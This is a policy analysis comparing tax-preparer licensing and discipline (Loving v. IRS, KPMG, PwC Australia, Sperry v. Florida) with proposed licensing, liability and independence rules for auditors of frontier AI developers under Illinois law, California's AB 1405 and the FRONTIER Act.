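Kavanaugh found support in the statute's history. Congress passed it as part of a law on compensation for horses and other property lost in military service, and for 125 years no administration had read it as covering return preparers. Congress had meanwhile written specific penalties for preparers, such as fines for failing to sign a return, which would hardly have been necessary if the IRS already had a general power to discipline them. The court did not believe that Congress had intended such a minor provision to grant such a broad power.

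The court left it to Congress and the president to decide whether licensing preparers was a good idea, though Kavanaugh acknowledged that stricter regulation might be wise. The requirement to hold an identification number survived because it rests on a different statute.

*Loving* also ended a potentially informative experiment. If the examination had become compulsory at the end of 2013, the IRS could have compared the accuracy of the same kinds of return before and after. No one has had that opportunity at a national level since.

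For AI auditing, the case mainly shows why the wording of a licensing law matters. An auditor does not represent the developer, so a power to regulate representatives would not cover auditors, and courts might not let an agency read an old statute broadly enough to license a new occupation. California's AB 1405 avoids part of this problem by expressly letting the state's agency adopt standards of competence for registered auditors.

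### The position in 2026

Twelve years after *Loving*, most paid preparers still do not have to show that they know any tax law. According to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), about 870,000 people held a preparer number for 2025. About 519,000 had no professional credential and had not joined the IRS's voluntary training programme. Another 56,000 had joined the programme but had no other credential.

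In February 2026 GAO repeated its advice from 2014 and 2022 that Congress should let the IRS set professional requirements for all paid tax preparers. In 2025 it had estimated that this could save $100 million or more. The recommendation rests on GAO's earlier studies, not on a new comparison of licensed and unlicensed preparers.

One of those studies, from 2016, comes closer to such a comparison. GAO examined random audits for 2009 to 2011 and found that preparers without credentials made more errors on refundable tax credits than other kinds of preparer. They also did worse than taxpayers who prepared their own returns and volunteers in free tax clinics sponsored by the IRS. The volunteers do not need a professional licence, but they must complete training and follow ethical standards. Their results suggest that training and supervision may matter more than the licence itself, though the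 clinics serve only eligible taxpayers, who may have simpler returns.

According to CFO Dive, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who speaks for taxpayers within the IRS, said that returns from preparers without credentials accounted for 96% of the total dollar amount of audit adjustments. This share is less useful than an error rate for judging quality, because it also depends on how many returns these preparers file and which returns the IRS chooses to audit.

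Congress may now act on part of the advice. The Senate passed the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, a package of 65 changes to tax administration, on 30 September 2026. Erb (2026), in *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*, reports that it would impose standards on certain paid preparers. Cohn (2026), in *Senate committee drafts wide-ranging tax administration bill*, reports that the July draft would have required continuing education for unlicensed preparers. If the final law relies on education alone, it will be closer to California's system than to Oregon's. On 10 November, business groups were still urging the House to pass the bill, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act* (2026) shows. The bill will lapse unless the House passes it before the current Congress ends in January.

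### The United Kingdom

Britain let anyone sell tax advice until 2026, so it might also show the effects of having no licence. Watkins and Aston argued in their TaxWatch study that clients and the public finances were at risk from advisers who were not overseen by any professional body.

Research tax credits became the best-known example. They reward companies for spending on research and development, and many specialist firms offered to prepare claims for a share of the money. The British tax authority checked a random sample of claims for 2020–21 and estimated that error and fraud accounted for 16.7% of the scheme's cost, or £1.13 billion.

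The estimate shows that many claims were wrong, but not that unregulated advisers were to blame. It covers claims prepared by chartered accountants, by unqualified firms and by companies without an adviser. The error rate was about 24% in the programme for small and medium-sized companies and about 4% in the one used mainly by large companies. Small companies may choose different advisers, but they also have fewer tax staff and may find the rules harder to follow. Since August 2023 companies have had to name any agent who helped with a claim, so the tax authority could now compare claims from similar companies whose advisers do and do not belong to a professional body.

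Mandatory registration began in May 2026. Advisers who deal with the tax authority for clients must register with it and meet conditions such as keeping their own tax affairs up to date. They do not have to pass an exam, hold a qualification or join a professional body. Registration can therefore exclude some people with a record of misconduct, but it does not screen out an honest adviser who misunderstands the definition of research.

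The system is too new to show results. If claims become more accurate over the next few years, registration will be only one possible cause, because the government has also changed the rules for research credits and increased its checks on them.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The nearest evidence from AI comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

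The auditor needs no licence, but must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

Most people with some statistical training can do the main calculation. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law does not set a pass mark.

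For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that greatly influence a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no posted report ignored the law or had nothing to audit.

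Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply to them. This selection effect would distort any attempt to judge auditors by their published findings, because a lenient auditor could produce the same reports as a strict auditor with unusually good clients.

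For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. A licence could settle that disagreement, but it would not give auditors a right to the data.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had also waited for complaints and received only two.

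None of this research measured whether the auditors did their calculations correctly, so Local Law 144 cannot show whether licensed auditors would have done better. It does show that an audit law can fail before the auditor's competence matters. Illinois has avoided one of these weaknesses by using revenue and computing power to determine which developers need an audit, which leaves developers less room to decide that the law does not apply to them.

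### How a regulator could measure audit quality

The tax studies depend on an independent check, since IRS auditors can calculate how much tax is missing from a return. AI auditing mostly lacks such a check, and no one can calculate how much danger an auditor overlooked.

Part of an AI audit could still be measured the way GAO tested preparers. A regulator could invent a developer's records, hide several breaches of its safety framework in them, and give the same file to different audit teams. One breach might be a missing approval, and another a test that ended after the model's release. The regulator could then count the breaches each team found and compare teams whose leaders had passed an examination with teams whose leaders had not. This would test how well teams check records, but not how well they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is harder.

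Such a test would also avoid a problem that affects most of the tax evidence, where clients choose their own advisers. A developer that expects a bad result may likewise look for a lenient auditor, so a count of the failings auditors report would partly reflect who hired them. Giving every team the same file removes that effect.

However, the auditors would know they were being tested and might work harder than usual. To see how they behave with a paying client, the regulator would have to repeat a random sample of completed audits. Illinois has not given any agency this job, and its officials may not be able to demand the unredacted reports. There will also be few audits to repeat, because the law applies to so few companies.

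Legislators who want to know whether a licence improves audits would need to measure the quality of audits before introducing one. The first Illinois audits, in 2028, could provide the baseline that GAO lacked in Oregon.

The tax evidence modestly supports a licence with a demanding examination for work that has clear answers, but gives little support to registration or compulsory training alone. Oregon is the only case here that combines an examination with results for thousands of preparers, and even there the true benefit could be close to zero. For the two preparers who showed the mechanic both refunds, a reason to be honest would have helped more than another examination.

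## Whether the threat of losing a licence works with few clients

The threat of losing a licence could give professionals a reason to be honest, because one who helps a client cheat risks losing the fees from every other client. This argument is convincing for a tax adviser with hundreds of clients. It is weaker for an AI auditor, because few companies develop frontier models, and each could therefore supply a large part of the auditor's income.

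### One fee against the whole practice

To see how much the number of clients matters, suppose a client asks a professional to overlook a violation. If the professional refuses, the client leaves and the practice loses a share *s* of its income. If the professional agrees, the client stays, but with probability *p* the authorities find out and close the practice.

A professional who refuses loses the share *s* for certain. One who goes along loses everything with probability *p*, which is an expected loss of *p*. Refusing therefore has the smaller expected loss only when *p* exceeds *s*.

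A tax adviser with 400 equal clients loses 0.25% of income by refusing one of them, so refusing is the better financial choice if complying carries more than a 0.25% chance of losing the practice. For an auditor with five equal clients, the threshold is 20%. An auditor with a single client loses all its income by refusing, so refusing is never the better financial choice.

The calculation assumes that the client always leaves, that the auditor doesn't replace the lost fee and that both losses last equally long. It also leaves out conscience, the risk of prison and any bonus for going along with the client. Some of these assumptions affect the threshold a great deal. For the auditor with five clients, it would fall to 5% if a client would leave only one time in four. It would rise to 60% if two other developers also left because they heard the auditor was strict.

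### How many clients an AI auditor could have

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named four developers that the June draft's audits would cover: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The later FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed IVO. Its cosponsor Scott Franklin said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance.

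If one IVO assessed four developers for equal fees, its threshold would be 25%. If two IVOs shared the work equally, each would have a threshold of 50%, and if four IVOs had one client each, refusal would never pay. Competition among IVOs, which Fathom hopes will improve their methods, could therefore make each more dependent on its clients. A single IVO would be in a stronger position because developers could not replace it, but the government would find it hard to revoke the only licence.

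An IVO could reduce its dependence by taking other work, such as the yearly compliance audits that the bill requires of smaller frontier developers. It might also work outside AI. But it would have to stay independent of the AI industry to keep its licence, which could rule out lucrative consulting for the same companies.

Having thousands of clients makes a large accounting firm safer only if misconduct in an AI audit would put its other income at risk. Suppose a firm earns 2% of its income from AI audits, divided equally among five developers, so that each supplies 0.4%. If the firm would lose only its AI audits for misconduct, it risks 2% of its income to keep 0.4%, and the threshold is still 20%. If it would lose all its business, the threshold falls to 0.4%. This strengthens the case for relying on CPA licences, which cover much more than AI work.

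A firm's partners may also have different incentives from the firm. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Based on revenue alone, Andersen should have been willing to lose Enron, but Enron made up most of the lead Houston partner's work. Langenbucher notes that a penalty on a firm may do little to deter the individuals inside it. A personal licence would help because the partner who signs the report would also have something to lose.

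### How a tax adviser's mistakes come to light

The calculation also depends on the chance of getting caught. A tax authority has its own information about the client. American employers report wages to the IRS, and banks report interest, so a computer can compare those figures with the return. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1% of income when the payer both reports it and withholds tax, and about 55% when others report little or none of it.

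The IRS examines fewer than 1% of individual returns in a typical year, but an adviser who cheats for many clients gives it many chances to notice. If each return had an independent 1% chance of examination, an adviser who filed 100 false returns would have a 63% chance of having at least one examined. The IRS could then use the adviser's identification number to find the rest. An AI auditor with five clients produces so few reports that examining them at the same rate would not catch many failures.

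EU tax authorities also get information from advisers themselves. Mulligan and colleagues describe DAC 6, a rule adopted in 2018 that requires advisers to report certain cross-border tax arrangements. The authority that receives a report shares it with other member states. Even so, the researchers found little evidence on how often advisers face sanctions for helping clients with undesirable tax avoidance, and some of this work drew attention only after leaks such as the Panama Papers. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate *p*, even for tax advisers.

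### What could expose a careless AI audit

The AI schemes differ in how much officials could learn without relying on the auditor.

| Scheme | Other sources of information | Official check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Illinois** | Developers' reports of safety incidents | No routine check |
| **California's register** | Complaints from the public or the auditor's staff | The state agency may investigate and remove the auditor |
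| **White House Accord** | None required | None |
| **FRONTIER Act** (not enacted) | Incident reports and developers' summaries of internal risks | The Under Secretary may order another assessment or revoke the licence |
| **EU AI Act** | Market surveillance and the AI Office's own evaluations | The notifying authority may suspend or withdraw a notified body's status |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a tax examination. Under the U.S. House text, the Under Secretary could require a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and could read the unredacted report and supporting materials. Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

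The bill does not require a different IVO to do the repeat assessment. An IVO that checks its own findings has a reason to confirm them, so the Under Secretary would need to choose another one. The bill would also require an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. This requirement relies on the IVO to report itself, so it would help correct honest mistakes but would not expose a dishonest IVO.

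Government testing could supply evidence that does not come from an IVO. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a federal centre that would license IVOs and also evaluate AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that a White House executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which some developers can share models with the government before release. These tests might reveal a danger that an auditor missed, but a developer can decline to take part.

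Having few developers makes it feasible for the government to re-examine every report, since four developers with a report every six months would produce only eight a year. If the government detected half of the dishonest reports and revoked the licence each time, a dishonest report would carry a 50% chance of losing the licence, well above the 20% threshold for an auditor with five clients. The chance would be lower for bad judgements about the remaining risk, which are harder to detect.

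### KPMG's tax shelters

Detection is not enough to deter misconduct if the punishment costs less than the misconduct earns. In the late 1990s the accounting firm KPMG sold wealthy people tax shelters, which were complicated transactions that created paper losses for clients to deduct from real income. The law required promoters to register certain shelters with the IRS.

In a 1998 memo, a KPMG tax partner estimated that an average sale of one of these shelters would bring in $360,000 in fees and expose the firm to a penalty of no more than $31,000 for breaking the registration rule. He recommended against registering the shelter, and KPMG did not register it. On those figures, the firm would have made money even if the IRS had caught every sale. Senate investigators made the memo public in 2003.

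In August 2005 KPMG admitted to a fraud that had generated at least $11 billion in false tax losses. It agreed to pay $456 million, close its tax practice for wealthy individuals, accept limits on its other tax work and let an outside monitor supervise its compliance. Prosecutors charged the firm with conspiracy but agreed to drop the charge if it kept to these terms, and they later dropped it.

KPMG kept its right to audit companies. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier after it was convicted of obstructing justice, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction too late to save the firm. Only four very large accounting firms remained, and listed companies needed them. The government would face a similar problem if it had licensed only two or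 three IVOs, because revoking one licence could leave developers without anyone to assess them. If IVOs expected officials to hold back, the threat of losing a licence would deter them less.

Most of the people charged in the KPMG case were not convicted. A judge dismissed the charges against 13 former partners and employees because prosecutors had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. A jury convicted two former KPMG employees and an outside lawyer in 2008.

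### PwC Australia

Peter Collins, a senior tax partner at PwC Australia, advised the Treasury on plans to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. He had signed confidentiality agreements but shared the plans with colleagues, and the firm used them to win work from companies the new rules would affect.

The tax office noticed in 2016 that some multinationals were quickly adopting structures that seemed designed to get around the new law. Its inquiries eventually reached the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers Australian tax agents. In late 2022 the board ended Collins's registration and barred him from reapplying for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest, but the firm stayed registered.

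PwC's larger losses came after the case drew publicity. In May 2023 a Senate committee published internal emails showing that the information had reached many people at the firm. The chief executive stepped down, and the Treasury referred the matter to the police. PwC then sold its government consulting business, which had supplied about a fifth of its revenue, for one Australian dollar. In 2024 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for promoting tax avoidance schemes from A$7.8 million to more than A$780 million.

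The regulator's sanction came about six years after the first signs of misconduct and did PwC little harm. As a major client, the government had more power over the firm because it could take its work elsewhere. An AI auditor with little government work would not face that pressure. Publishing audit reports would make it easier for clients and the press to punish a bad auditor, but California's AB 1405 does not require publication.

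### Penalties and lawsuits

A tax preparer can be fined without losing a licence. Under federal law, a preparer who takes an unreasonable position can owe $1,000 or half the income from preparing that return, whichever is greater. If the understatement of tax was wilful or reckless, the penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of that income. On a return that earned the preparer $20,000, the penalty for wilful or reckless conduct would be $15,000. The preparer would keep $5,000 even if the IRS always imposed the penalty, so deterrence also depends on other sanctions. Wilfully helping to prepare a false return is also a crime that carries up to three years in prison.

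Clients can sue a careless tax adviser for malpractice and may recover penalties or the cost of correcting a return. Such suits work best when the mistake has hurt the client. A client who wanted a false deduction has little reason to sue, and a court may reject the claim. Likewise, a developer that wanted a lenient audit would be unlikely to sue the auditor. People harmed by a dangerous model would have a reason to sue, but most would have no contract with the auditor.

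The FRONTIER Act would block most of those lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from all federal and state claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed materialises. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

That exception borrows its definition from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The injured person would have to show that the IVO acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification for doing so, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The person would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents from the IVO until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be liable.

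Suppose an IVO ignored missing test results to keep a client, and the model then helped hackers destroy $2 billion of property. The owners could not recover anything from the IVO, even if they proved deliberate misconduct, because the exception to its immunity covers only death and injury. The immunity does not cover the yearly compliance auditors, who need no licence, so a state court could still hold them liable if state law allowed the claim.

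Immunity would help small evaluation labs enter the market, because few of them could insure themselves against a catastrophe. But it would make revocation even more important as a deterrent, and officials would be reluctant to revoke a licence in a small market.

### Whether auditors should be strictly liable

Some legal scholars would instead make gatekeepers strictly liable, so that they must pay for certain harms even if they were careful. Langenbucher sets out several arguments for this. Outsiders may be more willing to sue than the client, who may want to spare an accomplice, and the gatekeeper cannot negotiate away their claims in its contract with the client. Courts would not have to decide how much care was reasonable. Supporters point to credit rating agencies, whose failures before the 2008 financial crisis had few consequences under ordinary negligence law. Some would limit the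 damages, for example by tying them to the fees the client pays.

Strict liability would add damages to the loss of the practice. If the two were equal, the threshold for an auditor with five clients would fall from 20% to 10%. Damages beyond what the firm's assets and insurance could cover would not deter it further.

Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI gatekeepers, at least for now. An accountant knows what "material" means in a set of accounts, but AI researchers still disagree about what terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" mean. AI laws are also new and often vague, so auditors and insurers cannot easily predict who would win a lawsuit. Auditors might protect themselves by recommending expensive precautions that do little good.

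Langenbucher also sees a risk of unfair lawsuits, because people often read too much into a certificate. An auditor hired only to look for bias could be sued over other faults in the model, which it wasn't asked to find and didn't have the access to find. Auditors who could not tell honest clients from dishonest ones might charge everyone more, which would penalise the honest ones.

The point about access applies less to IVOs under the FRONTIER Act. They could have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to judge catastrophic risk as a whole. Uncertainty about how to estimate that risk is still a good reason not to make them pay for every disaster, but it does not justify immunity from claims of carelessness. A court could tell that an IVO had ignored missing test results without settling how to measure catastrophic risk.

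Ordinary negligence law can also produce inconsistent results. After the scandal over PIP's industrial-silicone breast implants, Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations as the notified body, while French courts found the same firm negligent, allowing thousands of women to claim compensation. The EU's highest court had left liability to national law. A federal negligence rule in the United States could avoid such a split by stating what an IVO must check.

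Mulligan and colleagues list compulsory professional indemnity insurance as a possible reform for tax advisers. An AI licensing law could combine such insurance with capped liability for negligence. Insurers would have a reason to examine an auditor's methods and charge careless firms more, though they would have few past claims to help them set prices. The cap would leave most of a catastrophic loss uncompensated, but auditors would face a financial consequence less severe than losing their licence.

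### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Legislators could also make refusal less costly for auditors. Illinois lets the developer hire the auditor, as would the FRONTIER Act and a third-party verification bill published by the New York State Senate. Illinois also bans fees that depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for yearly compliance audits, but a developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

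Under pooled funding, which Anthropic has suggested, developers would pay into a common fund that paid auditors at fixed rates, so clients would not pay their auditors directly. Congress set up similar funding for the PCAOB, which relies on compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers. But a strict auditor could still lose work if developers chose their own auditors. The fund would also need independent managers, since developers who controlled it together could cut off an auditor they all disliked.

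**Rotation** would limit how much future income an auditor could lose by refusing. Suppose an auditor has five equal clients and expects to work for another ten years. Without rotation, losing one client costs it a fifth of its income for all ten years. If that client must change auditors in two years anyway, refusing costs a fifth for only two years, and the threshold falls from 20% to 4%. This assumes that the auditor can replace the client after each rotation and that future clients do not avoid strict auditors. Langenbucher adds that time limits can keep auditors from becoming too close to their clients. However, each new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems, and if there are only two or three IVOs, they might just swap clients.

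If the state appointed auditors, developers could not choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. To limit political pressure, officials could draw names at random from a list of qualified auditors, though this would make little difference if the list were very short. They would also have to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest and make sure that each had the right expertise.

The best evidence for these remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a system that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. In the second year, it also paid auditors more for accuracy.

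Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was about 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The auditors in both groups came from the same profession, so the improvement did not depend on a new credential.

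The experiment tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The rechecks also relied on instruments that could measure the pollution again, so the method would transfer best to the parts of an AI audit that a second team can repeat.

The FRONTIER Act would allow some of these changes, since its regulations must cover IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office would also use its yearly report to recommend ways to preserve IVOs' independence. But the bill requires each very large developer to retain its own IVO, so a full system of state appointment would probably need an amendment.

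## Whether overlapping credentials bring accountability or confusion

Losing a licence is a weaker threat to a professional who can do the same work under another one. But a second credential can protect the public, because one authority may act where the other does not. American tax practice gets much of this benefit by holding everyone who represents taxpayers to the same conduct rules. AI auditing is acquiring overlapping credentials without shared rules. An accounting firm in California could soon hold an accountancy permit, a place on the state's register of AI auditors and a designation as an IVO. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the firm would also need a federal licence to do work under it.

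### A complaint against someone with two credentials

Suppose a tax adviser is both a CPA and an enrolled agent, so she answers to a state and to the IRS. A client complains to the state accountancy board and the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility that she invented deductions on his return and then defended them in an IRS examination.

If a state board revokes the CPA licence of someone who is also an enrolled agent, Circular 230 lets the IRS use an expedited procedure to suspend her from all practice before it. The suspension covers her work as an enrolled agent, even though that credential is federal. The procedure does not apply if she lost her state licence only for failing to pay the fee.

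If the IRS disciplines a CPA before her state board does, she can still sign financial audits until the board acts. But the IRS can notify the board, so the board does not depend on the client to learn about the case.

She may have to defend herself twice over the same return. The two authorities may also apply different standards of proof, so the board could clear her while the IRS suspends her. A second defense is expensive for her, but the split result is not very confusing for clients, because each authority decides only about the right it controls. Clients would be more confused if she could lose the right to represent taxpayers under one credential and keep it under the other.

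### *Sperry v. Florida*

Conflict is more likely when one government permits work that another forbids. Alexander Sperry was not an attorney, but he had registered with the U.S. Patent Office and prepared patent applications for clients from an office in Tampa. The Florida Bar sued him for practising law without a licence, and Florida's highest court ordered him to stop.

In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that order aside. It agreed that preparing patent applications for others was the practice of law, and that Florida could ordinarily reserve such work for attorneys. But Congress had let the Patent Office decide who could represent applicants, and the office admitted non-attorneys. Florida's rule would have given the state a veto over that federal decision, so federal law prevailed.

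The ruling protected only the tasks that went with preparing and pursuing patent applications, and Florida kept control over the rest of legal practice. The Court also pointed out that the Patent Office tested and disciplined its practitioners. The office had found no significant difference in ability or ethics between attorneys and other practitioners.

The case would matter for AI auditing if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. If the federal government then licensed an IVO that had not joined California's register, *Sperry* suggests that California could not stop it from doing an assessment required by federal law. California might still require the IVO to register before doing the assessments of compliance with state law that AB 1405 covers.

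That line could be hard to draw. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and the federal bill would require something similar. A single check of whether a developer had followed its framework could therefore test compliance with both state and federal law. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating whether the federal licence replaces state registration.

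### South Korea's dispute over tax work

South Korea licenses tax agents as a separate profession, but for decades it also gave every attorney the tax agent's qualification automatically. From 2004, new attorneys still received the qualification, but the law barred them from registering to do the work it covered.

In April 2018 the country's Constitutional Court ruled that this complete ban was incompatible with the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation. It reasoned that tax work includes interpreting and applying tax law, which attorneys are trained to do. The court left the legislature to decide which tasks attorneys could perform and what training they would need, and gave it until the end of 2019 to change the law.

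The legislature missed the deadline, and the country had no settled registration rule for almost two years. In November 2021 the legislature allowed attorneys who had qualified between 2004 and 2017 to do most tax agents' work after training, but not bookkeeping or confirming the accuracy of certain business returns. Attorneys who qualified after 2017 no longer receive the tax qualification.

The South Korean compromise divides the work by task. An AI law could do the same by letting accountants report on a developer's records and requiring a technical specialist to sign the findings on dangerous abilities. Legislators would need to settle that division before the first audits, because the delay in South Korea left both professions uncertain about their rights.

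### California's special rules for accountants

California legislators amended AB 1405 in August 2026 to take account of auditors who already hold an accountancy licence. The enacted text carried by CalMatters still requires accountants to register, pay the fee, keep records and display their registration number in advertisements.

The official digest says that accountants are exempt from some requirements on reporting information to the agency. The operative text does something different. It treats accountants as already meeting two sets of requirements:

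- **The contents of the audit report.** This applies if the report addresses the subject matter that the law requires.
- **Independence, objectivity and competence.** This applies to attestation and other assurance engagements.

In both cases the accountant must follow all applicable professional standards, including California's Accountancy Act and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. The special treatment covers people with a current California licence, out-of-state accountants authorised to practise in California, and firms with a permit.

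This makes sense because an accounting firm would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules for one audit, and the accountants' rules are more detailed. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, had argued that the bill's basic rules should not override stricter ones that already governed independent auditors elsewhere.

But under the arrangement, two auditors doing the same job may have to meet different standards. For instance, an accounting firm follows the AICPA's independence rules instead of the 12-month limit on using a client's former employees. Other auditors must disclose gaps in their access, but whether an accounting firm must do so depends on what the law means by addressing the required "subject matter".

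The law creates a larger problem over competence, because it also treats accountants as meeting any further professional standards the agency adopts. If the agency required every audit team to include someone with experience of testing AI models, an accounting firm could apparently satisfy the law without such a person by meeting its own profession's competence rules. Those rules would still forbid the firm to take on work it could not do, but the agency could no longer decide what competence requires.

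The treatment also extends to a firm's owners and employees when they act within the scope of its permit. An engineer at an accounting firm would work under the accountants' rules, while one doing the same tests at a specialist lab would work under the agency's. The law makes no comparable provision for attorneys, so an attorney who led a covered audit would have to register and follow the ordinary rules as well as the state bar's.

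### Who disciplines a registered accountant

If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has violated AB 1405, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy in writing. The board must then investigate under its existing powers and tell the agency what it found and what it did. The law sets no deadline for this.

The wording leaves some doubt about the agency's own role. Its power to investigate complaints applies "except as provided" in the section on accountants, but that section assumes the agency has already determined that a violation occurred, without explaining how it would do so. Another clause makes any violation grounds for removal from the register, with no exception for accountants. The agency could argue that this clause lets it remove an accountant, but it is unclear whether it would have to wait for the board.

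AB 1405 also requires the board to report back on a case that the agency sends it, but not to tell the agency when it disciplines an accountant for something else. If the board revoked an accountant's CPA licence over a fraudulent financial audit, he would lose the special treatment for accountants, but the law would not automatically remove him from the register of AI auditors. He could apparently go on selling covered AI audits under the ordinary rules.

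He could not present his work as a CPA's report, because practising public accountancy without a valid permit or practice privilege is a crime in California (CalMatters, *AB 1175*, 2025). He might also have to correct his entry on the register within 90 days if it mentioned the licence. But a client who did not check could still hire an auditor whom another state body had found unfit.

### The Board of Accountancy's objections

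The board predicted some of these problems in a statement included in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It expected inconsistencies in who would perform the audits and how, and significant differences in the cost of the reports. It warned that this "could lead to the potential of overlapping regulatory responsibilities". The authorities might then need to coordinate, which would cost more. The board concluded that these outcomes seemed to contradict the bill's goals.

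It commented on an earlier version that had no special rules for accountants. The August 2026 amendments addressed part of the objection by sending accountants' cases to the board. But they also added a separate set of standards for accountants to the law, so the inconsistencies remain.

In 2026 the board's legislative committee discussed AB 1405 and SB 813 along with three other AI bills. According to Starbridge's *California Board of Accountancy Legislative Committee Legislative Committee Meeting*, a short third-party summary, the committee compared the criteria, oversight and professional standards for AI auditors who are not CPAs with the requirements for CPAs. The earlier warning was mainly about too many regulators, whereas this concern was that some auditors might be regulated too little. Both problems can exist at once, since a state can subject accountants to two regulators while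 supervising their competitors lightly.

It is unclear whether the board opposed the final bill. CalMatters lists it as an opponent without giving a date, but a Senate list of opponents verified on 25 August 2026 leaves it out. The board licenses one of the professions competing for this work, so it is not neutral. But it has experience disciplining people who sign audits, and the Government Operations Agency will have to acquire that experience.

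An earlier version of SB 813 would have brought the authorities closer together. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a commission whose members would have included the president of the accountancy board and the Attorney General, or people they chose. The commission would have written the procedures for suspending or ending an AI auditor's registration, and it would have belonged to the same state agency as the department that contains the accountancy board.

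The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to judge technical standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other industry that uses AI. That is a good argument against having them write the standards, but a weaker one against having such a group coordinate discipline. The final version of SB 813, as CalMatters shows, covers only the designation of IVOs, so an auditor's registration, IVO designation and accountancy licence can each end separately.

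The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that a coalition of industry groups, including TechNet, made a related complaint about the bill's whistleblower protections. The coalition argued that federal and state laws already protected whistleblowers, and that another set of rules could confuse them about where to report and might even suggest that the existing laws did not apply.

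Legislators kept the protection. An employee of an accounting firm will be able to report misconduct to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency's website, as well as the accountancy board. Having several places to report does less harm than having several codes of conduct, because a worker needs a response from only one place. The agency must also share misconduct reports with other state agencies that need them for enforcement.

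### When several professionals each see part of a case

Even clear disciplinary rules may fail if no single professional knows enough to recognise the misconduct. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch (2010) criticised legal scholars for usually analysing gatekeepers as if each worked alone. A company that sells shares to the public typically relies on investment banks, law firms and auditors together. Their work is interdependent, and a fraud may be visible only to someone who can combine what they know. Tuch argues that liability rules should account for how these professionals affect one another.

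Adding professionals can make a violation more or less likely to be noticed. Suppose one careful professional has a 50% chance of noticing it. If three work independently and just as carefully, the chance that at least one notices it is 87.5%. But if each relies on the others and does less work, so that each one's chance falls to 20%, the combined chance is 49%, slightly lower than with one careful professional, even though the client is paying three.

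The result is worse if the person in charge needs all three parts of the evidence to see the violation. Suppose each professional has an 80% chance of noticing their part and an 80% chance of passing on what they notice. The chance that all three parts reach the person in charge is about 26%. If the rules made the professionals always pass on what they noticed, the chance would rise to about 51%.

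An AI audit could easily have this problem, for example if an accounting firm, a technical evaluator and a law firm shared the audit of a frontier developer whose safety framework includes the biological weapons test described earlier.

The accounting firm finds a complete file. The developer tested the model before release, and the score was low enough that nobody had to approve the release. The evaluator repeats the test and gets the same score, but also finds that the score would exceed the limit if the model could search scientific papers. The attorneys learn that the developer added that feature after the test. They conclude that, under the framework's wording, the change did not create a "new model", so the developer did not have to test again.

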